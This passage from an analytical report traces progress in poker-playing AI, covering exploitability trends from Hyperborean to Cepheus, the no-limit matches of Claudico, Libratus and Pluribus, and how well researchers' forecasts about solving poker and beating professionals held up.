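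The size of the largest game solved is not near any such limit, because no-limit hold'em is vastly larger. This trend starts in 2005 with Rhode Island hold'em, which has 3.94 million information sets. It was the largest game with hidden information solved at the time by more than four orders of magnitude, according to MIT lecture slides credited to Sandholm. If the previous record dated from Koller and Pfeffer's work in 1997, the record size grew by an average of about half an order of magnitude a year over those eight years, close to the 0.57 a year of the next seven.

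Chess has been steadier. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the best program's yearly rating from 1984 to 2018, measured by games between programs. The most notable jump equaled four years of progress and came in 2008, when the testers introduced faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program. Because chess ratings come from match results, the fairest comparison in poker is how much programs lose to Cepheus, which doesn't show a jump either.

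### Which measure answers which question

On a linear scale, Alberta's programs improved more between 2007 and 2011 than in the three years to Cepheus. Their exploitability, the amount of money a perfect opponent could win from them, fell by 192 mbb/g in the first period and 105 mbb/g in the second.

A log scale is better for judging how close a game is to being solved. The number of hands needed to reveal a flaw grows with the inverse square of exploitability, so halving exploitability quadruples the hands needed. Suppose an opponent plays the best response and wants a 95% chance of being ahead. Using the earlier standard deviation of 5,000 mbb a hand, the number of hands is

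(1.64 × 5,000 / exploitability)²

This gives about 760 hands against the 2007 Hyperborean, 6,000 against the 2011 version and 69 million against Cepheus. At 200 hands an hour, the first two would take about 4 and 30 hours, and the third would take 79 years of 12-hour days. For a claim that the game is essentially solved, the last step was much larger than the earlier ones.

A program's loss to Cepheus is a better guide than its exploitability to how it will do against strong opponents that don't adapt, such as most programs in the annual competition. CFR-BR was about two-thirds less exploitable than the 2011 Hyperborean, but their losses to Cepheus were not clearly different.

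The size of the largest game solved measures how much researchers can compute, not how well a program plays. Slumbot set the 2012 record with 3.8 × 10¹⁰ information sets, but its exploitability that year was 91 mbb/g. CFR-BR reached a lower exploitability, 37 mbb/g, with an abstraction less than a sixth as large.

### Algorithms, computers and a new target

Alberta's two 2012 strategies make it possible to divide the 6.75 halvings between 2011 and Cepheus into three steps.

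| Step | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Halvings | Years at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same abstraction, solved with CFR-BR | 106 to 37.1 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Finer abstraction, also solved with CFR-BR | 37.1 to 26.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| No abstraction, solved with CFR+ | 26.6 to 0.986 | 4.8 | 12.8 |

The step to CFR-BR is the clearest case of a gain that came from the algorithm, because the abstraction stayed the same. The finer abstraction took far more memory but brought only a small gain. About 70% of the total improvement came from removing the abstraction.

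An abstraction sets a minimum exploitability that more computing can't lower. In the full game, the only errors come from stopping the solver early and from rounding, so researchers can keep reducing exploitability by running it longer. The size of the jump therefore depends partly on when they stopped. If Alberta had stopped at 10 mbb/g, the jump from 2011 would have equaled about 6 years of progress instead of 15, and if it had reached 0.1 mbb/g, about 24.

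Solving the full game took both a faster algorithm and a lot of computing power. Waugh and colleagues used 640 processors for almost six days, or about 10 core-years, to compute the 2009 grafted strategy. Cepheus took 900 core-years, roughly 86 times as much. Having more processors made the project much quicker but probably wasn't what made it possible, because 640 processors as fast as the later ones, with enough storage, could have done the same work in about 17 months.

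The algorithm may have mattered more. In the matching pennies test described earlier, ordinary CFR needed about ten times as many iterations as CFR+. If that were also true of hold'em, the 68.5-day run would have taken nearly two years on the same computers. This is only a rough guide, because matching pennies is very different from poker. Compression also helped by reducing how much data the computers had to read and write.

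Johanson and colleagues credited the decline in exploitability up to 2010 to larger and better abstractions, which faster solving and new hardware had made possible. Once the group could calculate exploitability, it began designing algorithms specifically to reduce it. This change in goal probably explains some of the sudden improvement after 2011, since exploitability had previously fallen as a by-product of other work.

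### No-limit has no comparable series

Between Claudico's loss to professionals in May 2015 and Libratus's win in January 2017, the result swung by 239 mbb/g. That looks very large next to the changes in limit hold'em. It is also too large to be luck alone, since combining the two matches' standard errors gives a margin of about 130 mbb/g either way.

But the two results aren't directly comparable, because only Dong Kim and Jason Les played in both matches. Together they nearly broke even against Claudico, losing about 10,000 chips over 40,000 hands, or 2.5 mbb/g. Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, who didn't play Libratus, together won more than the human team's final lead. Against a team without them, Claudico might have looked about as good as its opponents, and the later swing would have seemed much smaller.

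The other no-limit matches are even harder to fit into a series. Most of DeepStack's opponents were not heads-up specialists, and Pluribus played six-player games in which each player started with half as many big blinds as in the heads-up matches. The prizes also gave players different incentives in each match.

AI Impacts doesn't calculate a jump for a data point with fewer than two earlier ones, because there is no trend to compare it with. Libratus has only one comparable earlier result, Claudico's match against heads-up specialists. Exploitability can't provide a trend either, because researchers have only lower bounds on it for full no-limit hold'em.

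Matches between programs are a little more informative. Libratus's blueprint alone did no better than break even against the previous champion, Baby Tartanian8. This suggests that stored strategies were improving slowly and that solving subgames during play produced a sudden gain, but it is only one comparison, between programs from the same university.

Wins and losses against professionals can also make steady progress look abrupt. After the later correction for luck, Polaris was ahead by similar margins in 2007 and 2008. But it lost the first match and won the second, which makes it look as if programs overtook people between the two.

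### Forecasts about solving poker

In 1995 Koller and Pfeffer were solving games with tens of thousands of nodes, or points in the game tree, and expected to reach hundreds of thousands soon. They doubted they could solve full-scale poker completely. By 1997 they were more pessimistic about anyone solving it. Pena (1999) quotes their judgment that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so."

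Bowling and colleagues cited this forecast when they announced their solution to heads-up limit 17 years later. Heads-up limit is full-scale in the sense that people play it for high stakes, but Koller and Pfeffer's example was five-card draw, in which players can exchange cards. They put its game tree at more than 10²⁵ nodes, over 30 million times the number of states in heads-up limit. No-limit hold'em is far larger still, and nobody has solved it to a comparable standard. The forecast was wrong about heads-up limit, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, but it still holds for much larger forms.

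Koller and Pfeffer predicted the method more accurately. In 1995 they suggested grouping similar deals together and solving the smaller game. Billings and colleagues did this for two-player hold'em in 2003, shrinking the game by a factor of 100 billion, and their programs could beat strong human players. Koller and Pfeffer also expected, based on experiments with small games, that such strategies would be very close to optimal, but Alberta's 2007 entry was still exploitable for 298 mbb/g, even though it came from a much larger abstraction than the 2003 programs did.

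### Forecasts about beating people

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, including playing poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The 37 researchers who answered the poker question gave a combined median of 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020.

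Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted this milestone as met when Brown and Sandholm published the Pluribus result in July 2019, about six months before the original median forecast. Grace and colleagues had calculated that median by averaging people's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a curve to each person's answers from the same data and took the median of the curves' parameters. This moved the forecast about a year and a half later, to the middle of 2021, which was about two years too late.

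The forecast looks even later given the survey's definition of "feasible", which was that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone in less than a year if it chose to. If a laboratory finished in July 2019 after less than a year's work, the milestone was already feasible before then. Counting back a full year to July 2018 would make the two medians roughly one and a half and three years late.

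Pluribus is also an imperfect match for the milestone. The main event of the World Series of Poker is a tournament with thousands of entrants, in which the blinds rise, stacks become very uneven, and players are out when they lose all their chips. Pluribus started every hand with 100 big blinds, and nobody tested it in a tournament. However, a player could meet the milestone without being the best in the field, because luck matters so much in a single tournament.

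A single early milestone doesn't show that researchers generally underestimated AI. Zhang and colleagues calculated that researchers' 2016 answers implied about four of the milestones they examined would be met by the start of 2022, with a 95% interval of one to seven. They counted two that had been met, one by Pluribus and one by a program that outperformed people on a set of Atari video games.
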